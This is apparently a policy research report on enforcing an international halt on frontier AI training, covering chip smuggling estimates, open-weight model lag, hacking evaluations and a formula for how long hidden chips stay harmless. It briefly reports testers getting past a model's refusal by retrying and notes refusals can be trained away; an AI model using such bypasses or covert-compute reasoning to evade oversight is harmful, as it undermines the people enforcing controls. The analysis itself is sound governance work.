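Epoch AI arrived at the figure by separately estimating how many chips are diverted from legitimate supply chains and how many are sold in China, since every smuggled chip has to pass through both steps. The first estimate, based on indictments and investigative reports of diversion, had a median of about 530,000 chips. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by how much each one sells and came to about 700,000. The agreement is moderately reassuring, but some of the same chips probably appear in both estimates.

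Two cases account for nearly 90% of the about 282,000 H100-equivalents in the known allegations. In one, American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent it on to China, although they explicitly allege the arrival of only $510 million worth. In the other, reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Most of the allegations are unproven, and nobody has shown where Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips went.

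The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about 25% of it, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates of about a quarter for tax evasion and a third for corporate fraud. There is no direct evidence for the smuggling detection rate, and the estimated total depends heavily on it.

In customs records for 2024 and 2025, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. As with Megaspeed, the gap appeared when somebody compared two records of the same goods. A chip registry would make that comparison routine for every chip. But investigators mostly learned about these shipments after the chips had gone, and to enforce a halt they would need to know before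 anyone had used them.

Smuggled chips might be less of a problem for a treaty that included China than the figures suggest. They are hidden mainly from the US government. Because selling them is not illegal inside China and dealers advertise fairly openly, the Chinese government could probably order the owners to declare them. American inspectors would still have no sales records to check the declarations against, and an error of 660,000 chips in the starting count could hide several frontier-scale runs.

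Legal exports at least leave a record. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200 chips for Chinese customers by early March 2026, then stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. Nvidia planned to resume in mid-March, once it had approval. An H200 is as fast at arithmetic as an H100 but has more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

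Such sales would put many more chips in a country that has not agreed to inspections, but the seller would know how many there were and who had bought them. Counting the chips later would therefore be easier than if they had been smuggled, though harder than if they had never been sold. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

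### What growth does to the count

The stock of chips is growing so fast that any count goes out of date within months. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of new chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence for this is not statistically significant. By the end of 2025, 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold. Nvidia's 23 million in 2026, plus chips from Google, Huawei and others, should bring the total to around 50 million by the end of that year.

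Counting in H100-equivalents also understates growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in ordinary arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A hidden stock of newer chips could therefore do more inference than older chips with the same H100-equivalent count, which matters if a violator wants to run many agents instead of training a model.

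Compute is also getting cheaper. Two of the smuggling cases involved only H100s, which cost about $25,000 each at the manufacturer's price. Megaspeed's missing chips, mostly next-generation B200s, cost about $15,000 per H100-equivalent, nearly 40% less. Over a longer period, the speed of leading AI supercomputers has grown about 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost has doubled each year, which implies that the same computing speed costs about a fifth less each year.

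As chips get cheaper, more people will own them. Sixteen H100-equivalents, the size at which the MIRI draft requires registration, would cost about $250,000 at the B200 price, half of what Scher and colleagues quoted for 2025. Fithian remarked that a company buying $10 million of computers shows up in tax records, but that sum buys more chips as prices fall. It once bought 400 H100s, now buys about 650 H100-equivalents, and would buy about 2,000 after five more years if prices fell by a fifth each year. Tax records would still reveal a frontier-scale cluster, but they would become less useful for finding a smaller one that could still break a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

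If governments tracked every new chip, growth would shrink the share of chips that have no traceable owner. The table compares two cases, both starting at the end of 2026 with 5% of the existing stock untraceable, which carries forward Koopmanschap and Barten's 1 million out of 20 million. In the first case, governments track every new chip from then on. In the second, nobody tracks new chips and 5% of them keep disappearing. Both cases assume that the whole stock grows 2.5-fold a year. The numbers are in millions of H100-equivalents.

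| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock | 50 | 125 | 313 | 781 |
| Untraceable chips, new ones tracked | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Their share of the stock | 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Untraceable chips, new ones not tracked | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15.6 | 39 |

With tracking, the untraceable share falls to 0.3% of the world's compute within three years. That would matter a great deal in a race, because somebody with so little compute is unlikely to overtake the leaders. It matters much less for enforcing a fixed limit, because most of the 2.5 million chips would still be there in 2029. The share would also fall more slowly under an actual halt. If governments held production at about 30 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly the 2026 level, the share would still be 1.8% after three years. If they switched production to inference-only chips and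 retired the old ones, hidden chips would make up a growing part of the world's remaining training capacity.

The bottom row gives the stronger reason to start early. On these assumptions, a one-year delay would add 3.8 million untraceable chips, more than all previous years combined. The 5% could well be wrong, and it might fall without any new tracking, since investigators have recently broken up several large smuggling operations and looser export controls reduce the incentive to smuggle. But even if only 1% of the 75 million chips sold in 2027 went missing, inspectors would have 750,000 more to find, which is more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

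## Open-weight models and the number of developers

With a complete count of chips, governments could limit new training, but they could not recall models already published. A halt would therefore start from the models publicly available on its first day and would have to restrain every developer able to train a better one.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

When a company keeps a model's weights private (a closed model), customers send their requests to its servers. The company can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. People can pass the files on and run them on private machines that nobody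 monitors. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 under a custom licence. The licence may restrain honest businesses, but copies that others have downloaded would keep working even if Moonshot deleted its own.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo this with a little more training. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI's testers got past this without retraining it, by trying again a few times.

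Weights that a developer shares with only a few people are somewhat easier to contain. Barnett thinks authorities might still stop them from spreading, but would find it extremely difficult to confirm that nobody had made another copy.

The simplest use of published weights during a halt would be to run the model, which can already cause harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received the update containing them. Someone with the weights could also fine-tune the model for a particular task, study how it works, or use it to write training data for another model.

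The most worrying use of open weights is as a base for further training, because the holder doesn't have to repeat the original pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of K3. Sixteen H100s would need more than eleven years to repeat that training, but only about ten weeks to reach the MIRI draft's cap on further training.

### What a halt could still hold back

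A halt can't take away the capabilities of models whose weights have already been released. It can make it hard to get far beyond those capabilities, because training a much better model still takes a lot of compute.

The floor could rise a little during a halt, as people gave existing models more time on each problem, better tools and some further training. It could rise much more if a company released the weights of a closed model it had trained before the halt. A ban on training wouldn't prevent this, so governments would also need to ban companies from releasing the weights of the most capable closed models.

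The effect on open-weight developers also depends on where governments set the training limit. In Epoch AI's data, the leading open-weight models released between July 2025 and January 2026 took about 4 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The MIRI draft would ban all of those runs. Under the limits that Miotti and Aguirre propose, open-weight developers could repeat them without a licence, unless Aguirre's rule on counting teacher models' compute applied. They could keep training and publishing models until they had matched the frozen frontier.

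Followers might not need much more compute to catch up with the leading developers. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 about six months earlier with an estimated eleven times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, and xAI's Grok 4 had scored 147.4 with an estimated 86 times as much. Epoch AI calls the compute estimates for both American models speculative, but even a sizeable error would not close the gap. A ban on training above 10^27 FLOP would therefore stop the leaders immediately and the followers only after they had caught up.

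Newer open-weight models may be harder to train under a low compute limit. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly three times as many as K2.5, so it probably took more compute to train.

### How far open-weight models trail

To measure the lag, analysts look for the date on which a closed model first did as well as the open-weight one. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the formula:

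lag = D − T

D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used average of benchmarks, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that score. But by June 2026 the best closed model scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was much further behind the frontier than a lag of 3.4 months might suggest.

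Several groups have applied this idea to different tests. Epoch AI uses its general index. AISI looks only at hacking, with 70 short tasks and a set of simulated computer networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation covers five subjects in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The most recent figures come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Measured by | Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
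|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general index | leading models, as of October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | general index | leading models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | attack on a simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | five subjects, including hacking | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
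| Epoch AI | index of hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | furniture assembly, from photos | leading models, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Raschka | scores of earlier frontier models | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | scores of earlier frontier models | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |

Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag rose from three months to four, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. The two results are compatible because Epoch AI averages many skills over all the leading models, while AISI tested two models on one skill and warns against drawing conclusions about others. Epoch AI's one-month change is also small compared with the uncertainty in its scores. The range for Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, is 148 to 159, wider than the 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models.

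The choice of tests seems to matter more than the date. By DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it eight months behind, level with GPT-5. CAISI's method comes from school testing, and treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, and CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on a mathematics competition, scoring 97% against 100%, but scored 44% against 78% on a private test of translating programs between programming languages. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which the Chinese model did badly.

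A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, found the same pattern across many models. Public benchmarks understated how far open models lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, probably in part because developers can train for tests they can see. The private figure may be somewhat too high, since testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may not run them as well. The true lag in general ability is probably between four and eight months.

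The lag shows little sign of disappearing soon. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (June 2026), Dborin extended a trend line through the Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap would reach zero on that date. He didn't believe this projection, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro still 93 days behind.

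The gap may have started to widen since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65. Part of this 18-point gap comes from new benchmarks in the index, on which Chinese models do worse, so it isn't comparable with the 9-point gap between GLM-5.2 and the frontier in June.

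Hacking is the dangerous AI skill with the best evidence. AISI's main network test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. On a separate test of attacks on the Chrome browser's software, K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. K3 could therefore already attack small, badly protected networks, but the hardest skills had not yet reached open-weight models in the summer of 2026.

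AISI regards the lag as preparation time for people who defend computer systems. Governments that planned to impose a halt after a warning would have roughly the same time. If a closed model showed a catastrophic ability, they would have perhaps four to eight months to stop others from training and publishing an equivalent, which is very little time for an international treaty.

### Frontier-level models on small machines

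Open-weight models are a greater obstacle to a halt if people can run them on ordinary equipment. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag in real use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones to particular benchmarks.

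The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 57 billion weights at 4.5 bits each, so it can't hold the old frontier model. It runs a much smaller model trained later with better methods, and that later training might be illegal during a halt. Under the MIRI draft, for example, a developer would need approval to train a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B, which would fit on the card. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. That forecast depends on small models continuing to improve, and a strict halt would slow that improvement.

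Running the largest open-weight models directly takes much more memory. Most of them are "mixture of experts" models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion at a time, so it needs modest computing speed but enough memory to hold all of them. *HyPAIC* (Ha, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory needed at 562.5 gigabytes. The desktop AI computers sold by Nvidia and AMD have 128 gigabytes, which is enough for at most 227 billion weights. The paper estimates that running Kimi K2.5 at an acceptable speed takes eight of Nvidia's machines linked together, which cost about $38,000 at $4,699 each.

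Ha and colleagues, who work at the memory maker SK hynix, propose a single desktop computer that could do the same job, but they have only simulated it. The design keeps the weights in a new kind of stacked flash memory, which holds more than ten times as much as the memory in today's AI chips, and keeps the current conversation in ordinary memory. The simulated machine was about as fast as the eight linked ones. But the specifications of the new memory are still changing, and they call power and cooling significant challenges.

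If someone built the machine, it would make it easier to run large models at home but would help much less with training. The design relies on weights that never change, because frequent rewriting wears out flash memory, and training changes the weights at every step. The existing machines are also too slow for large training runs. Even at their advertised peak speed, in very low-precision arithmetic, eight of them would need about eight years to perform 10^24 operations.

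The largest models are also becoming too big for small clusters. At the same 4.5 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take up nearly 1,600 gigabytes, more than the 1,280 that the MIRI draft allows in an unregistered cluster. The cluster's owner could compress the weights further, probably with some loss of quality, or use a smaller model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, needs 900 gigabytes and would still fit.

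### Who can train near the frontier

There is no official list of companies able to train frontier models, but benchmark scores give a rough count. In August 2025, GPT-5 led the Epoch Capabilities Index with a score of 150.0. The table shows seven developers that, according to Epoch AI's data, had a model at about that level or above by the end of April 2026.

| Developer | Country | Model | Released | Score | Weights |
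|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | closed |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.5 | closed |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | closed |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | not stated |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 | closed |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | open |
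| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | April 2026 | 150.2 | not stated |

DeepSeek brings the count to eight, since CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5. xAI came close in July 2025 with Grok 4, which scored 147.4, and Amazon has since joined the group with Ergo. So the number of developers at this level went from one to about eight in less than nine months, and all of them were American or Chinese. CAISI noted in November 2025 that more Chinese companies were reaching the frontier within China and among open-weight models. The count misses any developer whose models Epoch AI has not tested, including secret military projects.

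More developers can now match the frontier of several months ago, but the number close to the current frontier has hardly grown. When GPT-5 came out, xAI, Google and Alibaba all had models within five points of it. In late May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led with a score of 159.4, and Google, Anthropic and Meta had models within five points of it. Alibaba's best model was nine points behind.

Money and chips explain much of this. The 100,000 chips that Fithian thinks OpenAI needed for GPT-6 Astra would cost about $1.5 billion at the B200 price of $15,000 per H100-equivalent. A thousand H100s, which a company can often rent, would finish a run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about 67 days. Once one developer has gone first, others can therefore get by with equipment worth one or two per cent as much.

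The followers may also be falling further behind. Tom's Hardware reports that the US government has tightened its rules on renting out computing power in Asia to Chinese companies. It also says that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has reportedly delayed releases because it has fewer advanced chips. American companies are also making it harder to distil their models. The article estimates that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months.

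### What each additional developer adds to enforcement

A new company in a country that has already joined a halt adds a manageable amount of work. Under Choussat and Khoja's plan, for example, inspectors would need offices, interviews and access to logs at one more company. The chip count would not change much, because the new company would buy or rent its chips from the same few suppliers.

The spread of AI development to a new country is a bigger problem. Barnett points out that a halt could plausibly start from an agreement between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies, because the two countries lead both AI development and world politics. If AI development spread to more countries, negotiators would have more governments to satisfy, possibly including some not clearly aligned with either power. Any of these governments could refuse inspections, and the others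 would have to monitor it. Unless they all trusted a common inspectorate, governments would have to check each other in pairs, and the number of pairs grows from one with two governments to ten with five.

Open weights create another difficulty, because one permissive developer is enough to make a dangerous model available to everyone. Suppose that each company with such a model had a 10% chance of publishing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would publish is 34% with four companies and 57% with eight. The real chances are unknown and not independent, but dangerous models are harder to keep private when more companies have them, even if most of those companies are careful.

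Developers can also become less open. Meta used to publish the weights of its Llama models but offers Muse Spark only through its own servers, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max. Business reasons can also lead companies to publish weights, as with Amazon's release of Ergo. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are the first open-weight models able to do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. That gives customers a reason to want such models and competitors a reason to supply them.

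Chip controls can limit the number of capable developers, since anyone who wants to train a strong model needs the hardware. They work without a treaty, but they encourage companies to look for other suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips. American inspectors could not count those chips without Beijing's consent.

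## How many years the window might last

Suppose a halt began today and someone had already hidden a stock of chips. Better training methods would let those chips achieve more each year, until the owner could train a dangerous model on them. Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a control stops working its "enforcement breaking point." They write that the pace of progress in methods and hardware determines how long present controls stay viable, but they examine fixed cluster sizes and leave the timing to later work.

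A short formula gives a rough idea of the timing. Its results are an illustration, not a forecast, because one of its three inputs is little better than a guess.

### A rough formula

Let R be the compute needed to train a dangerous model with today's methods, C the compute that the hidden chips deliver in a year, and g the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed each year. After t years, the violator needs only R ÷ g^t. The window closes when that amount has shrunk to C, because the hidden chips could then finish the run within a year:

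R ÷ g^t = C

t = ln(R ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)

R is the guessed value. The illustration sets it at 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, Fithian's estimate in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* implies at least 10^27 FLOP, which would make R at most five times as much.

For C, suppose the violator has 10,000 hidden H100s, about the size of site that satellites begin to miss. Suppose also that they average 40% of the usual 10^15 operations a second, to allow for breakdowns, idle time and slow links:

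10,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 s ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

R is then about 40 times C. The table shows how many years better methods take to close that gap and the gaps for other numbers of chips.

| Hidden H100s | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 | 9.2 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 14.8 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.1 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
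| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values from 3 to 60 cover the range of estimates Barnett cites. The first column shows the case where limits on research slow progress to 1.5-fold a year. Nobody has measured how much such limits would slow progress, and Koopmanschap and Barten list the question as future work.

The top and bottom rows are limiting cases. The MIRI draft doesn't require the owner of sixteen H100s to declare them, so the window would last only about nine years at threefold progress even if inspectors found every larger cluster. A million chips is roughly the number that Koopmanschap and Barten could not trace to an owner. Someone who held all of them and started the run on the first day of the halt could finish it in less than five months, though it is unlikely that one owner has them all.

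Because the formula is logarithmic, errors in R or in the number of chips have a fairly small effect on the answer. A tenfold error in either changes it by 2.1 years if g is 3, and by 5.7 years if g is 1.5. The rate of progress matters more. Slowing it from threefold to 1.5-fold extends the window for 10,000 chips from 3.3 years to 9.1. To get the same 9.1 years at threefold progress, inspectors would have to find all but about 19 of the 10,000 chips.

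The one-year limit on the run is arbitrary. A violator who starts immediately needs 40 years with today's methods, and would finish sooner by waiting for better ones. The run that finishes earliest lasts 1 ÷ ln(g) years. If g is 3, that is about eleven months, close to the assumed one year. If g is 1.5, it is two and a half years. In that case, the violator would start after 6.8 years and finish after 9.3, about nine months sooner than by waiting until a one-year run was possible. But inspectors would have two and a half years to notice the run, instead of one.

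### What a year's delay costs

If governments wait a year before starting a halt, methods keep improving at the full rate, and the stock of hidden chips may keep growing. Suppose methods improve threefold in that year and the hidden chips double. The gap between R and C then shrinks sixfold. At the slower rate of progress during the halt, the years lost are:

ln(3 × 2) ÷ ln(1.5) ≈ 4.4

One year of delay cuts a 9.1-year window to 4.7 years. If governments tracked new chips during that year, the hidden stock would not grow, and the window would shrink by ln(3) ÷ ln(1.5), or about 2.7 years. The table gives the length of the window from the day the halt begins.

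| Halt begins | No tracking of new chips before the halt | Tracking from today |
|---|---|---|
| today | 9.1 years | 9.1 years |
| in one year | 4.7 years | 6.4 years |
| in two years | 0.2 years | 3.7 years |

The untracked stock of chips may more than double each year. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with total chip sales, a one-year delay would shorten the window by about five years. If methods improved sixfold a year before the halt instead of threefold, the same delay would shorten it by 6.1 years, even if the stock only doubled each year.

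The loss is this large only because the calculation assumes that research limits work once the halt begins. If methods kept improving threefold a year during the halt, a year's delay would shorten the window by 1.6 years with doubling chips and by exactly one year with tracking, but the window would be only 3.3 years long even without the delay.

The same arithmetic applies to a halt that governments enforce only in part. If they limit research but hidden chips go on doubling, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1.5 × 2, or 3, each year. If they stop the supply of hidden chips but don't limit research, it also shrinks threefold a year. The window lasts 2.1 years with neither policy, 3.3 years with either one alone, and 9.1 years with both. A government that has to start with one policy might prefer chip tracking, which is easier to check, but it would get most of the benefit only after it also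 limited research.

Developers' own use of AI is another reason why delay could be harmful. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A member of the project's team argues, in the discussion under the group's follow-up post *Additional research for Plan A*, that secret projects are much more worrying if the deal starts once AI systems can automate coding, or later. The deal in the scenario starts a year before that point, and the team member would prefer an even earlier start. In the formula, a late start might mean that the violator begins the halt with a much higher g than the historical record suggests.

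A late halt can also reduce safety, even if governments can enforce it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that pauses for twelve months while its computing power keeps growing. The developer's existing model poses some danger throughout the pause, so waiting adds risk. In one scenario, a pause at the start adds 0.028 to accumulated risk during the wait and reduces later risk by 0.201. These two effects cancel out if the pause begins 12.8 months in, and a pause that begins later raises total risk.

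Those numbers come from a stylised scenario and don't measure enforceability. They also depend on risk rising only in proportion to the speed of development. If risk rose more steeply, rapid catch-up afterwards could wipe out the benefit of an early pause too.

### How far away the danger is

R could be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. Today's methods may not produce a dangerous model with any amount of compute, or an existing model may already be dangerous enough.

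A commenter under the Plan A post estimated that running a human brain takes about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of one H100. Twenty years at that speed comes to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, below the threshold at which the MIRI draft would ban training. Nobody knows how to train an AI as efficiently as a child learns, and estimates of the brain's computing speed vary widely, so the comparison is a poor guide to current methods. But it suggests that a completely new approach could make R far smaller than the illustration assumes.

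A more practical way to choose R is to start from a guess about when dangerous AI would arrive without a halt. One forum commenter used this approach to estimate how much time a freeze on compute would gain. Compute for the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, and methods improve threefold, so together they multiply effective compute by about 13.5 a year. If dangerous AI is five years away at that pace, better methods alone would take about 12 years to cover the same ground:

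5 × ln(13.5) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 11.8

The freeze would therefore gain about seven years. The commenter assumes that everyone may keep training at today's largest scale and that nobody exceeds it, so the estimate doesn't show whether the freeze could be enforced.

But R can be calculated from the same trends. If dangerous AI is T years away and the largest run today takes 10^27 FLOP, the low end for Astra, then R is 10^27 × 13.5^T. The table applies this formula to a violator with 10,000 hidden H100s.

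| Dangerous AI without a halt | R in FLOP | Window if g = 1.5 | Window if g = 3 | Window if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| already reached | 10^27 | 5.1 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| in 7 months | 5 × 10^27 | 9.1 years | 3.3 years | 2.1 years |
| in 1 year | 1.4 × 10^28 | 11.5 years | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |
| in 2 years | 1.8 × 10^29 | 17.9 years | 6.6 years | 4.1 years |
| in 5 years | 4.5 × 10^32 | 37 years | 13.7 years | 8.4 years |

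The original assumption of 5 × 10^27 FLOP is thus pessimistic, equivalent to assuming that dangerous AI is about seven months away. People who think it is five years away should expect a much longer window, even with fairly fast progress in methods. They should also expect the window to shrink with each year governments wait, because the table starts from today.

The bottom row is the least reliable because it assumes that threefold yearly progress continues for 13.7 years, which would cut the compute needed more than three-million-fold. The forum commenter doubted that such trends can continue indefinitely, because a model has to absorb a certain amount of information however good the method is. If some minimum amount of compute is always needed, the window could be longer than the formula gives, or might never close for a violator with few chips.

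### What else would shorten or lengthen it

Several omissions make this estimate of the window too long. If a violator could replace nine-tenths of the training with more inference, R would fall tenfold and the window would shrink by 2.1 years at threefold annual progress. Starting from a published model would shorten it by the same amount if further training needed only a tenth of R. The two effects might add up, which would leave almost nothing of the 3.3 years.

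Automated research is more serious because it changes g. In an unlikely extreme case that Epoch AI considered, efficiency would improve 100,000-fold within a year, and a 40-fold gap would close in less than four months. A halt that began before AI systems could automate research would avoid this only if nobody could build such systems under the limit.

Other omitted factors would lengthen the window. A frontier developer uses much of its computing power for experiments rather than the final training run. If a violator could spare only a quarter of the hidden chips' time for the final run, the window would be 1.3 years longer if progress is threefold a year and 3.4 years longer if it is 1.5-fold.

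The violator would also lack the practice that developers get from each generation of models. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a developer who had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, though by an uncertain amount. AI companies also get revenue, talent and useful data from their products, which a secret project would mostly lack. If a violator skipped several generations, part of the first large run might well be wasted.

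Hidden chips also wear out. If a tenth of them failed each year and the owner couldn't replace them, the window would grow from 3.3 to 3.7 years at threefold annual progress, and from 9.1 to 12.3 years at 1.5-fold.

Better detection could extend the window much further. If inspectors found half of the remaining hidden chips every year, the gap would close only 1.5-fold a year at threefold progress, and the window would last 9.1 years instead of 3.3. To keep it open indefinitely, they would have to offset improvements in methods by finding at least a third of the remaining chips each year at 1.5-fold progress, or two-thirds at threefold. Chips become harder to find as the remaining sites get smaller. AI Impacts notes that a fixed training limit gets harder to monitor as the world's total compute grows, although monitoring may improve too.

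### Breakout time

The formula's end point is based on the assumption that inspectors could notice a run and governments could stop it within one year. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was likewise meant to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The breakout-time proposal modelled on that deal calls for two to three years for AI. Its author argues that AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment, and wants an estimate of three years so that governments would still have one year if the estimate were badly wrong.

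This margin shortens the window. If 10,000 H100s were hidden, governments could guarantee a breakout time of two to three years for only 2.3 to 2.7 years at threefold progress, and for 6.4 to 7.4 years at 1.5-fold progress. If 100,000 were hidden, the guarantee would last three to eight months at threefold progress.

In the Iranian case, inspectors could keep the breakout time roughly stable by limiting centrifuges and the stock of enriched uranium. With AI, the breakout time shrinks even if the violator does nothing, because researchers elsewhere improve the methods. If progress is threefold a year, the 10,000 chips would need 4.4 years for the run two years into a halt, and 1.5 years a year later. According to the proposal, a better model also helps its owner develop a successor, whereas one batch of enriched uranium doesn't speed up the next. If so, the last stage before a dangerous model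 would be the quickest.

For these reasons, the author wants a limit that governments can lower at any time. If a more efficient training method leaked, governments could withdraw the most capable permitted model or reduce the number of chips an owner may hold. The author believes that AI systems able to improve themselves without human help are one to two years away at the current pace, so a breakout time of two to three years would already require a return to less capable models. The author suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

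That part of the proposal is weak because nobody can prove they have deleted every copy. A government that kept a secret copy would have a shorter breakout time than its rivals believed. Limits on declared chips have a similar weakness, since they don't cover chips that are already hidden. The limits would still help against a government that openly abandoned the agreement and seized the declared chips, which may be the more likely way for a halt to end.

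### How other estimates compare

Published figures for how long a halt could last range from months to more than a decade. They are hard to compare because they measure different things.

| Source | Duration | What it times |
|---|---|---|
| Mint and Nautilus, on the hardwired pause | about 10 years, perhaps more | a verified pause on training beyond today's frontier |
| AI Futures Project | 10 years | the delay to superintelligence in a recommended scenario |
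| Forum commenter | about 7 years gained | the effect of freezing compute if danger is 5 years away |
| Another participant in the same discussion | at most 5 to 10 years | how long a slowdown that starts now would stay stable |
| Gan | 1.6 years | how long cooperation pays in a model with assumed payoffs |
| Barnett | a few months | how long a halt could do without limits on research |
| Illustration, 10,000 hidden H100s | 3.3 to 9.1 years | until a one-year secret run is enough |

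Barnett's figure is much shorter than the illustration's 3.3 years without research limits. The two would agree if progress were close to sixtyfold a year, or if a violator had 100,000 chips and progress were at least sixfold a year. He may also be cautious, since he is describing when governments would need the limits, not when a dangerous run would become possible.

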